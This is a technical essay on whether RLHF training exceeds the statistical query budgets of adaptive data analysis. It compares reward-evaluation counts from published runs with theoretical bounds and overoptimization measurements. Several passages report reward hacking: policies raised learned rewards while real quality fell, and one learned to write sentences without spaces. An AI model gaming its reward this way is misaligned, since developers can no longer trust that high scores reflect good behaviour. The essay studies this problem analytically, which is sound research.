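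A curator is efficient if its computing time is polynomial in n and in d, the number of bits per data point. The results assume that the number of possible data points, 2^d, grows faster than any polynomial in n, since a sample that covers nearly every possibility can answer any query. They also assume that the analyst knows the population in advance. Like most of modern cryptography, they assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The analyst needs them to encrypt its queries, so that the curator can read a query's values only on its own sample and learns nothing about the population from its other values. Hardt and Ullman show that their attack works without encryption against curators that look only at their own sample, including any that return sample means with or without noise.

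When d is on the order of n², Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for curators with unlimited computing power. These theorems settle how the budget depends on n but not how it depends on α. Bassily and colleagues noted in 2015 that the known impossibility results did not rule out answering up to about n²α² queries, while they could guarantee only n²α⁴.

### Thresholdout and its budget

The limits above apply to curators that must answer every query. Thresholdout, the reusable holdout from the coin-flip simulation, has an easier task. The analyst has full access to a separate training set, and the curator protects only the holdout set. As in the simulation, Thresholdout returns the training mean when the two sets agree to within a threshold T, and a noisy holdout mean when they don't. It also adds random noise to T before each comparison. Each disagreement reduces a budget B by one, and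 Thresholdout stops answering when B reaches zero. Without the noise in T, an analyst could change a query in tiny steps until the response switched from one mean to the other, and so work out the holdout mean almost exactly.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the whole exchange is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn), where σ is the scale of the noise in the released holdout means and n is the size of the holdout set. The number of queries doesn't appear in this formula. An analyst can check a huge number of ideas that hold up and pays only for those that overfit the training set. In the final guarantee, the number of queries m enters through logarithms, and the required holdout size is on the order of

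(ln(m/β)/α²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/α))}

So m can be exponentially large as long as B stays somewhat below n². But an analyst that keeps finding queries on which the two sets disagree will use up B quickly, and the guarantee doesn't extend past that point.

### How much data the guarantees need

With the constants that Dwork and colleagues state, their theorem requires about 209 million holdout points for 10,000 queries, an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and a budget of B = 100 disagreements. With a budget of one disagreement, it still requires about 2.1 million, while their simulation used 10,000 holdout points.

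The table compares this with other methods for the same number of queries, error and failure probability. The figures come from putting these values into the published formulas, or into Hoeffding's inequality for the two methods that use plain sample means.

| Method | What the analyst receives | Data points needed |
|---|---|---|
| All queries fixed in advance | Sample means | 650 |
| Normally distributed noise | Noisy sample means | 340,000 |
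| SparseValidate, 100 disagreements | Whether training and holdout means agree | 370,000 |
| Fresh data for every query | Sample means | 6.4 million |
| Thresholdout, 100 disagreements | Training means, or noisy holdout means after a disagreement | 209 million |

SparseValidate is a second method from the same paper by Dwork and colleagues. It reports only whether a query passes a check against the holdout set, and its proof relies on counting possible histories instead of on differential privacy. With m queries and at most B failures, there are at most m^B sequences of responses. Each sequence determines the analyst's next query, so it is enough for Hoeffding's bound to stay small when multiplied by m^B. The holdout size in the table assumes a disagreement threshold and a sampling error of 0.05 each. It is much smaller than 209 million, which suggests that the larger figure is due more to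 the method of proof than to a real need for data.

Thresholdout's guarantee compares better with using fresh data when there are far more queries. For a billion queries with the same B, the required holdout grows to only about 390 million points, whereas fresh data for every query would take 1.2 trillion.

Rogers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They tested an analyst that asked up to 40,000 queries, some random and some built to combine the results of earlier ones. For an error of 0.1, the best proven bounds for noisy answers and for Thresholdout gave no useful guarantee at the sample sizes they tried. Yet Thresholdout's actual error stayed below 0.1 for all 40,000 queries once the sample exceeded 5,000 points. Their method, Guess and Check, uses part of the data to propose an answer with a margin of error and the rest to verify it. Because only failed proposals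 weaken its guarantee, it guaranteed accuracy for about a hundred times as many queries as the best bound for noisy answers.

De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, present RadaBound, which returns exact sample means and stops when a measure of how varied the queries have been becomes too large. They report that it needs a holdout set orders of magnitude smaller than the method of Dwork and colleagues for the same guarantee. The leaderboard attack casts doubt on that guarantee. With 10,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, their stopping rule would still certify with 95% confidence that every error is below 0.08, but the final majority vote is off by about 0.10. (This calculation is not in their paper.) Their measure is valid for queries chosen independently of the sample, but the majority vote depends on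 the sample. Their experiments used a milder analyst that tried one feature at a time.

### Hostile analysts and natural ones

A common objection is that these budgets assume a hostile analyst. Steinke and Ullman's analyst knows the population, encrypts its questions and tries to reconstruct the sample, which no working scientist does. Rogers and colleagues likewise expect worst-case bounds to be extremely pessimistic for real sequences of queries. Researchers found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions, which supports this view.

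Zrnic and Hardt (2019) formalized the objection in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They describe an analyst by a state of knowledge that changes with each answer and determines the next query, and they restrict how that state can change. One kind of analyst gives less and less weight to old answers, while another is anchored to its early findings and changes its mind less over time. Neither can store thousands of answers and combine them all with equal weight in one final query, as the leaderboard attacker does. The error bounds range from those for queries fixed in advance to those for a worst-case analyst, depending on how strong the restriction is.

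The objection may help less with a policy in training. A scientist wants to know whether a result is true and may distrust one that looks too good, but a training algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, whether the increase comes from better responses or an accident of the sample. Kaggle competitors know that the final ranking will use unseen data, so they have a reason not to chase accidental gains on the public leaderboard. The only comparable restraint in the policy's objective is the penalty for moving away from its starting point.

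The leaderboard attack shows how much error adaptive queries can cause without any intent to deceive. The attacker needs no cryptography or knowledge of the population. It tries random variations and moves towards the ones that scored well, much as policy-gradient training does. Rogers and colleagues tested a refined version of this attack, with one adaptive query at the end, against a curator that adds normally distributed noise. On a sample of 5,000 points, the error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their proven upper bound, even with 50,000 queries, so by their theorem no analyst could cause more than 2.5 times as much error against that curator. Against Thresholdout, the same approach caused far less error than the bound allows, and attacks based on fingerprinting codes did no better.

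However, the leaderboard attack works so well because its submissions are unrelated to one another and there is nothing real to learn, whereas a policy's successive responses are similar and many of its early gains are genuine. Zrnic and Hardt also show that gradient descent counts as a natural analyst in some settings, which could help explain why it often overfits less than the worst-case theory suggests. In those settings, either each update shrinks the influence of earlier answers or later updates have less and less effect. Showing that fine-tuning a large language model meets either condition would take a separate argument. Rogers and colleagues point out that results of this kind are useful only when someone can inspect the analyst and verify its properties. That is hard to do with human analysts, but developers can read a training algorithm's update rule.

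## How many reward evaluations does training make, and do they fit the budget?

Published runs that train a language model against a learned reward model make roughly 200,000 to a million reward evaluations. Their reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or rankings. If n is the number of independent data points in the comparisons and the allowed error α is 5% of the score range, the number of evaluations exceeds the rough budgets of nα² for exact answers and n²α⁴ for noisy ones. This result can change with a larger allowed error, a different way of counting queries, or a different estimate of n.

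### Counts from published runs

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI language models to summarize Reddit posts. They released 64,832 comparisons and trained each policy for 1 million episodes. An episode is one scored response, so it counts as one reward evaluation. The policy with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 1,953 batches of 512 responses, and the policy with 6.7 billion parameters used batches of 256. The algorithm made four passes over each batch before it generated new responses. The extra passes reuse existing scores, which is post-processing, so they add no queries.

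Ouyang and colleagues trained each InstructGPT policy for 256,000 episodes, in 500 batches of 512. They used about 31,000 prompts, so each policy answered each prompt about eight times. All the policies trained against the same reward model. They report three model sizes, each trained in two ways, so the six runs made about 1.5 million evaluations in total. If a team uses the results of one run to plan the next, all of its runs draw on the same budget.

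*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced the summarization work with openly available models, again using 1 million episodes in batches of 512. It counts 92,858 comparisons in the training split of OpenAI's released data, more than the 64,832 in the original paper. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) trained policies on several preference datasets, with at most 60,908 comparisons from each, and took the training prompts from the same dataset as the comparisons. With one response per prompt, a single pass over such a dataset makes about as many reward evaluations as there are comparisons.

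DeepSeek deliberately limited its training against learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a last stage of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps, of which only the final 400 used learned rewards. At 512 responses per step, those 400 steps required at most 204,800 evaluations, and probably fewer, because reasoning questions in the same stage had rule-based rewards.

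DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times in place of people, with the order of the responses varied at random, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear preference. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the 400-step limit to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

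| Run | Reward | Preference data | Reward evaluations | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarizer, 1.3 billion parameters (2020) | Learned | 64,832 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 1,953 |
| OpenAI summarizer, 6.7 billion parameters (2020) | Learned | 64,832 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 3,906 |
| InstructGPT, one run (2022) | Learned | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | 256,000 | 500 |
| Open reproduction of the summarizer (2024) | Learned | 92,858 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 1,953 |
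| DeepSeek-R1, final 400 steps (2025) | Learned and rule-based | 66,000 comparisons and 106,000 safety labels | At most 204,800 (learned) | 400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Rule-based | None | 5.3 million | 10,400 |

The last row is there only to show scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from questions whose answers a program could check, and DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for such questions because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs. Other recent work operates on a similar scale. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives about 8,000 responses per step as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters, so a thousand steps would make 8 million evaluations. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, used about 170,000 questions to train models to decide when to use tools such as a search engine.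 The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

A budget for preference comparisons doesn't apply to rule-based evaluations. A program that checks an answer doesn't estimate its result from a sample of comparisons, so there is no n to put into the formula. Any flaw in the program is present from the first evaluation.

### One million evaluations and 65,000 comparisons

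The 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer makes a convenient worked example. Take n = 65,000 and suppose that every score is an exact sample mean, as in the kernel reward model, so that the theorems apply. The allowed error α is a fraction of the score range. (The calculations from here on are not in the papers.)

At α = 0.05, the budget is about 160 queries for exact answers (nα²) and about 26,000 for noisy answers (n²α⁴). One million evaluations are about 6,000 times the first budget and 38 times the second. The run could instead make one query per batch, for the mean score of its 512 responses. This counts as a single statistical query because the average of functions with values between 0 and 1 also has values between 0 and 1. The run then makes 1,953 queries, which is within the budget for noisy answers but still 12 times the budget for exact ones.

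These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The last two columns of the table include them, for a failure probability of 5%. Those columns come from the formula for fresh data and from the bound that Rogers and colleagues derived for normally distributed noise.

| Allowed error α | Exact answers, nα² | Noisy answers, n²α⁴ | Fresh data, with constants | Noisy answers, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
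| 0.05 | 160 | 26,000 | 43 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 650 | 420,000 | 149 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 2,600 | 6.8 million | 522 | 6,000 |

Whether training fits the budget depends heavily on α, because n²α⁴ grows 256-fold when α goes from 0.05 to 0.2. At α = 0.1, a million evaluations exceed both rough budgets, though they exceed n²α⁴ only by a factor of 2.4. At α = 0.2, they fit within n²α⁴, and the 1,953 batch means fit within both budgets. With constants included, a million evaluations are too many in every row, and the batch means fit only the budget for a noisy curator at α = 0.2.

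An error of 0.2 is very large for a reward model. The largest reward models that Huang and colleagues trained gave validation responses scores from about −3 to 11.8 on average, a range of 14.8 points, so an error of 0.2 is about 3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 3-point difference in score means that one response wins 95% of the time. A guarantee at α = 0.2 would therefore allow an error large enough to change a response's chance of winning from 50% to 95%. At α = 0.1, the chance could rise from 50% to 81%, and at α = 0.05 to 68%. Larger errors make the budget easier to meet, but the guarantee then provides little information about which response is better.

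For DeepSeek-R1, n = 66,000, so the rough budgets are nearly the same as above. Its 204,800 evaluations exceed both budgets at α = 0.05 but fit n²α⁴ at α = 0.1. Counted as 400 batch means, they also fit nα² at α = 0.1. DeepSeek set its limit because of reward hacking, not from a calculation like this.

### Scores, batches or rounds

Counting batch means makes the run look much smaller, but a mean isn't what the training algorithm uses. It needs to know which responses scored well, so it uses the score of each one. This is easy to see in group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each question it samples 16 responses, and response i with score rᵢ gets the weight

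(rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

If all 16 scores went up by five points, every weight would stay the same. The update depends only on the differences between scores, so a count of means leaves out the information the policy learns from.

Counting every score as a separate adaptive query, on the other hand, is too strict. The policy generates all 512 responses in a batch before receiving any of their scores, so a response can depend on scores from earlier batches but not on scores from its own batch.

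The fresh-data curator can take advantage of this by using a new part of the comparisons for each batch instead of each query. For k scores in total and a failure probability of β, the number of batches it can handle is

2nα² / ln(2k/β)

Although k may be very large, it appears only inside the logarithm. For the summarizer, with k = 1 million and β = 0.05, the formula allows 18 batches at α = 0.05, 74 at α = 0.1 and 297 at α = 0.2. The run used 1,953 batches, so it exceeds this limit too.

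DeepSeek-R1's training fits the budget better. In the earlier stage, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and divided them among 16 steps. If it did the same in the final 400 steps, the policy generated new responses 25 times. For 66,000 comparisons and 204,800 scores, the formula allows 20 rounds at α = 0.05 and 82 at α = 0.1, so the run would fit at α = 0.1 even with every score counted. But this guarantee doesn't cover the run, because DeepSeek did not split its comparisons and used the same helpfulness reward model to score every round.

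A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so only distinct responses count toward the budget. The larger budget, n²α⁴, requires noisy scores, and nobody adds noise in these runs. Sampling makes the policy's responses random, but the score for each response is still exact. The appropriate budget for a frozen reward model is therefore nα², and n²α⁴ would apply only if developers changed how they release the scores.

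With 1,953 exact answers, one for each batch mean, on 65,000 data points, the leaderboard attack would produce a false gain of about 0.055. This exceeds α = 0.05, so exact answers would not be safe against that attacker even if training used only the batch means.

Each of these counts leaves out part of what training takes from the reward model. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. also used a value function, a network that predicts the final score of an incomplete response, and initialized it with the reward model's weights.

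### How many independent comparisons are there?

The budgets also assume that the n data points are independent draws from one population, which makes n hard to determine for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,207 prompts, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. At α = 0.1, even 200,000 independent comparisons would give an n²α⁴ of 4 million, well above the 256,000 evaluations in one run. With only one data point per prompt, n²α⁴ is about 110,000, and the run exceeds the budget.

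The lower number is closer to the truth. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass overfit the reward model. They solved this by keeping the comparisons from each prompt together. Nine responses also have only 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking contains at most about 18 bits of information, while 36 independent choices between two responses would contain 36 bits.

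Prompts aren't fully independent either, because about 40 people supplied the labels. A textbook correction for data in clusters replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of data points per labeller and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same labeller. Here m is about 830. If ρ were only 0.01, the effective sample size would fall from 33,207 to about 3,600, and n²α⁴ at α = 0.1 would be about 1,300. The true correlation depends on the query. The InstructGPT reward models were almost as accurate for new labellers, so differences between labellers probably matter little on average. They could still matter a lot for certain kinds of response, and a policy in training may find those.

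The summarization data has another kind of dependence, so the sample was not a set of independent draws even before anyone trained a policy on it. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and included summaries from the current policy in later comparisons. Earlier labels therefore influenced which summaries later labellers saw. Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but each labeller also took 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, so some comparisons appear more than once.

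DeepSeek-V3 judged all 66,000 comparisons for DeepSeek-R1, so there is no variation between labellers. The comparisons are a sample of DeepSeek-V3's clear verdicts. A guarantee based on this sample would limit the error in predicting those verdicts, but not the difference between the verdicts and what people want.

### Runs that exceed the budget

Exceeding a query budget removes a guarantee but, as we saw with the Gaussian kernel, doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Training the summarizers, for example, took about 6,000 times as many evaluations as nα² allows at α = 0.05. Labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time, after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length. They judged the summaries without using the reward model, so a gain that existed only in its scores would not have shown up.

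More comparisons raise the budget, but they don't always produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues compared a reward model trained on one dataset with another of the same size trained on a larger mixture. The mixture raised the score on a benchmark for reward models from 61.0 to 79.8. But across 11 other benchmarks, policies trained against the two reward models averaged 62.2 with the single dataset and 61.6 with the mixture. If sampling error had been the main problem, more comparisons should have helped, but the evidence is weak because the mixture also contained different kinds of comparison.

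Staying within a query budget might not have prevented DeepSeek's reward hacking either. A query budget limits only sampling error, and this looks more like a gap in what the comparisons covered. The helpfulness reward model was trained only on questions that did not require reasoning, and the damage appeared in programming.

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues is the most direct evidence that the number of reward evaluations alone doesn't determine the result. All of their runs used the same comparisons, batch size and number of episodes (one million). GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy over the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. It chose those of two 1-billion-parameter policies less than 20% of the time, even though training had raised their reward. One of these two policies had learned to write whole sentences without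 spaces between the words. The lower accuracy of the smaller reward models may be part of the explanation. They matched 63% of human preferences in the validation data, compared with 69% for the largest.

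## Is the number of queries the right measure of optimization pressure?

A query count doesn't reflect how the analyst uses the answers. Suppose again that a competition scores submissions on 10,000 hidden labels, and that an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. If the attacker keeps the set with the highest score, that score will be about 1.6 percentage points too high. If the attacker submits the majority vote from the leaderboard attack, the final score will be about 10 points too high. Both methods use practically the same number of queries, but the majority vote uses a separate fact about every set, while keeping the best set uses only the fact of which set scored highest.

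A rival measure of optimization pressure is therefore how much the final choice depends on the answers.

### Selection bias and information

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turned this idea into a bound. Their analyst could report any of m results, φ₁ to φₘ, all computed from the same data, and reports φ_T, where the choice T may depend on the data in any way. Let μᵢ be the average of φᵢ over fresh datasets. The selection bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T, and it is at most

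σ · √(2I)

Here, I is the mutual information between the choice and the results, in nats. It is zero if the analyst chooses T beforehand, and it can't exceed log m. The scale σ describes how far a result varies from its own average by chance. The results must be "sub-Gaussian", meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The number of queries doesn't appear in the bound.

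The proof starts with the datasets on which the analyst chooses result i. Let Δᵢ be the average amount by which φᵢ exceeds μᵢ on them. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity X, the KL divergence of P from Q is at least E_P[X] − log E_Q[e^X]. Let P be the distribution of φᵢ on those datasets, Q its distribution on all datasets, and X = λ(φᵢ − μᵢ). The divergence is then at least λΔᵢ − λ²σ²/2. This lower bound is largest at λ = Δᵢ/σ², where it equals Δᵢ²/(2σ²). The average of these divergences over the analyst's choices is at most I, so the average of Δᵢ² is at most 2σ²I. Taking the square root gives the bound.

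For an accuracy measured on 10,000 labels, σ is at most 0.005. Keeping the best of 1,000 submissions uses log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so the bound is 1.9 percentage points, and the actual bias is 1.6. The majority vote depends on 1,000 yes-or-no facts at 0.69 nats each, or 693 nats, so the bound is 18.6 points, and the actual bias is 10. These figures are not in the paper. The bound is less than twice the actual bias in both cases, but the query count is the same for both.

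Information also depends on the data. Russo and Zou simulated an analyst who reports the highest of 1,000 noisy results, only one of which has a true mean above zero. As they raised that mean from 1 to 4 standard deviations, the analyst picked the same result more often, so the choice carried less information about the noise, and the bias shrank. Something similar may happen early in a policy's training. If some responses are clearly better than others, nearly any set of comparisons would steer the policy towards them.

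### Best-of-n as a non-adaptive analyst

Best-of-n sampling is a useful test because all its queries are fixed in advance. The policy writes n responses before the reward model scores any of them, and only the final selection depends on the scores. For the kernel reward model with 90,000 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with 95% probability, 60,000 scores are all within 0.018 of their infinite-data values. By a rough estimate, an analyst who chose queries adaptively and received exact answers could make only seven queries with the same accuracy.

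The easiest quantity to measure for a policy is its KL divergence from its starting point, K. If the starting policy does not depend on the comparisons, a response from the trained policy carries, on average, at most K nats of information about them, which is a standard result in information theory. By the bound above, sampling error can therefore inflate the kernel model's average score by at most √(2K/M), where M is the number of comparisons. For 10 nats and 90,000 comparisons, this is 0.015, however many evaluations were used in training. A neural reward model would need its own value of σ, and estimating it would require retraining the model on many fresh sets of comparisons.

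*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the same inequality to the whole rise in reward instead of the sampling error. Here σ is the spread of rewards among the starting policy's responses. If those rewards are sub-Gaussian, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats, so the ceiling is about 4.5σ. With normally distributed rewards, the actual gain is close to that, at about 4.3σ. The ceiling applies to both proxy and gold rewards. If the proxy were pure noise, the whole proxy gain of 4.3σ would be spurious, even though no query before the final choice was adaptive.

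The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the example of a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 earns the higher reward. The KL divergence of its best-of-n policy from the original model is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 10 nats at n = 60,000. They prove that the formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For n = 60,000, every response would need a probability far below 1 in 3.6 billion, which is plausible for a long essay but not for a one-word answer. The overestimate is harmless here, since a smaller KL divergence only lowers the ceiling.

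The assumption about tails matters more. If rewards were exponentially distributed, the best of 60,000 responses would gain about 10.6 standard deviations instead of 4.3. Mroueh adds a term proportional to K to the ceiling to cover such cases.

Rare flaws cause the same problem. Take the earlier example of a reward model that gives the maximum score of 1 to worthless responses making up one millionth of its training distribution. The standard deviation of its error is 0.001. Mistakenly using this as σ in the formula at 14 nats predicts a false gain of about 0.005, when the actual false gain is 1. The bound is correct with the error's sub-Gaussian scale of 0.19, since 0.19 × √(2 × 13.8) ≈ 1, but nobody could find that σ by measuring the error on ordinary responses.

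### The measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

These ceilings don't predict how much of a proxy gain is real. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure that carefully. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both scores. To make runs comparable, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

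One question from their experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With thirty thousand, it picked a definition of a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward is close to

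d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n

d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β how strongly overoptimization pulls the curve down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at 4 nats, for example, the best choice would be n ≈ 150, and the whole gain would be gone at 16 nats, or n ≈ 24 million. The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. (That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.)

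Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula still fitted, so it also describes data that played no part in choosing it.

Adaptive querying can't have caused the fall in gold reward under best-of-n, because every query was fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on unfamiliar responses, which they link to the coefficient β. They link α to ordinary selection on noise. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model under best-of-n, but only β changed much under reinforcement learning. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

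KL divergence depends on the number of evaluations differently in best-of-n and PPO. In best-of-n, doubling n adds 0.69 nats, so going from 60,000 responses to 120,000 raises the ceiling only from about 4.5σ to 4.6σ. In PPO without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long had about four times the KL divergence and twice the ceiling. The methods differ because each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n always samples from the original policy.

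However, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, such as choosing different synonyms, and every such change adds to the KL divergence. A tiny but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot. The ceiling σ√(2K) still holds for both methods, but PPO stays much further below it.

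They found that proxy reward was a better basis for comparison. The gold rewards of the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and later reached a higher gold peak. Adding an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward. The penalty's effect was similar to stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

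### How much reward can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response admissible with probability p, which stands for the overlap between prompts. Someone compares M pairs of responses without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The policy then sees the comparisons and the prompt, and picks an admissible response. If its average KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most K, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

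σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit on the gain from K and another from M. The limit from K uses the same inequality as Russo and Zou. The starting policy's choice is independent of the rewards, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The argument for M is mostly counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible for the prompt. The policy learns nothing from the comparisons about any other response, so choosing one of those has an expected gain of zero. At best, the policy takes the best response that is both compared and admissible, or an unknown one if all of those are below average. The largest of about 2pM independent normal rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average, where the 1 accounts for the option of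 choosing an unknown response.

For example, with p = 0.01 and 90,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.5 and the ceiling is 3.9σ. The ceiling stops rising at 7.5 nats of optimization, which best-of-n reaches at about 4,900 responses. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling only to 4.4σ.

The limit from M holds even for a policy with direct access to the comparisons. The proof doesn't involve a reward model, a curator or queries, so a policy can't exceed this ceiling by making more queries. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing all pairs within a set of about √(2M) responses allows a gain that, for a fixed p, comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling as K and M grow, even if the labels are noisy. This requires p√(2M) to be large, but it is only about 4 in the illustration above.

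But this is a ceiling on gold reward, whereas a query budget limits the error in the answers. If a proxy measured on the gold scale showed a gain of 6σ where the ceiling is 3.9σ, at least 2.1σ of the gain would be false. The theorem doesn't limit how far the gold reward can fall, or predict that it will fall. The proxy in their construction is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and a policy that optimizes such an estimate loses no gold reward, on average, from a larger K. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from something outside this construction, such as a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses badly.

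Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, generated 600 responses to each, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n they tried. They fitted curves of the form a + b · f(M) to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that each curve explains for the smallest proxy.

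| Function f(M) | Noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Growth with log M or √(log M) clearly fits better than growth with M or √M, but it is much less certain which of the first two is right. They are hard to tell apart because a log M curve and a √(log M) curve that agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the smallest proxy, the two fit almost equally well, with log M slightly ahead when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fits better by a small but statistically significant margin.

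The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Apart from best-of-n, the only optimization method was to reweight the same 8,192 responses in favour of high proxy scores, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning without training a policy. The labels came from the gold model, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, so neither set of results reflects the inconsistencies of human judgement. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores leaned towards low values instead of following a normal distribution, though the fits were still good.

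The assumption of independent rewards is harder to accept. It means comparing two responses teaches the policy nothing about a third, but a reward model is meant to judge responses that nobody has compared. If people always preferred polite answers, a few hundred comparisons could establish this, and a policy could then improve on any prompt, so the limit from M would no longer hold. The test prompts and their responses were new, so the model, taken literally, would put p near zero and predict almost no gain, yet the proxies did produce gains. It is better to read p as a rough stand-in for how well a reward model generalizes, which nobody can measure in advance. The limit from K doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the distribution of rewards under the starting policy.

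### What a query count still adds

A query count can limit information before a run begins, without anyone inspecting the analyst or measuring the final policy. Russo and Zou prove that the information in a series of adaptive answers is the sum of what each answer adds, given the earlier ones. If results are normally distributed and a curator adds noise with ten times their standard deviation, each answer reveals at most 0.005 nats, so 2,000 answers reveal at most 10 nats, whatever the analyst does with them. In the worst case, this method again gives the rough budgets of nα² for exact answers and n²α⁴ for noisy ones. But exact answers on a continuous scale have no such limit per answer, so for a frozen reward model the count alone doesn't cap the information.

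The query-budget theorems also guarantee, with high probability, that every answer is accurate, whereas σ√(2I) limits only the average error of the final choice, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Russo and Zou also bound the average size of the error, but with a constant that could be as large as 36. A developer who watches the proxy reward throughout training and stops when it levels off relies on many answers along the way, and would want the stronger guarantee of the query-budget theorems.

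The query count also partly reflects how much the policy has searched. In the earlier example of a flaw that affects one response in a million, a KL divergence of 14 nats is enough for a policy to produce only flawed responses, but the policy has to find one first. If it draws 60,000 responses from the starting distribution, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 6%. With a million responses, it is 63%. Training can find the flaw sooner if responses close to the flawed ones also score well, because each update then moves the policy towards the flaw.

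## What does a reward gradient add to a reward score?

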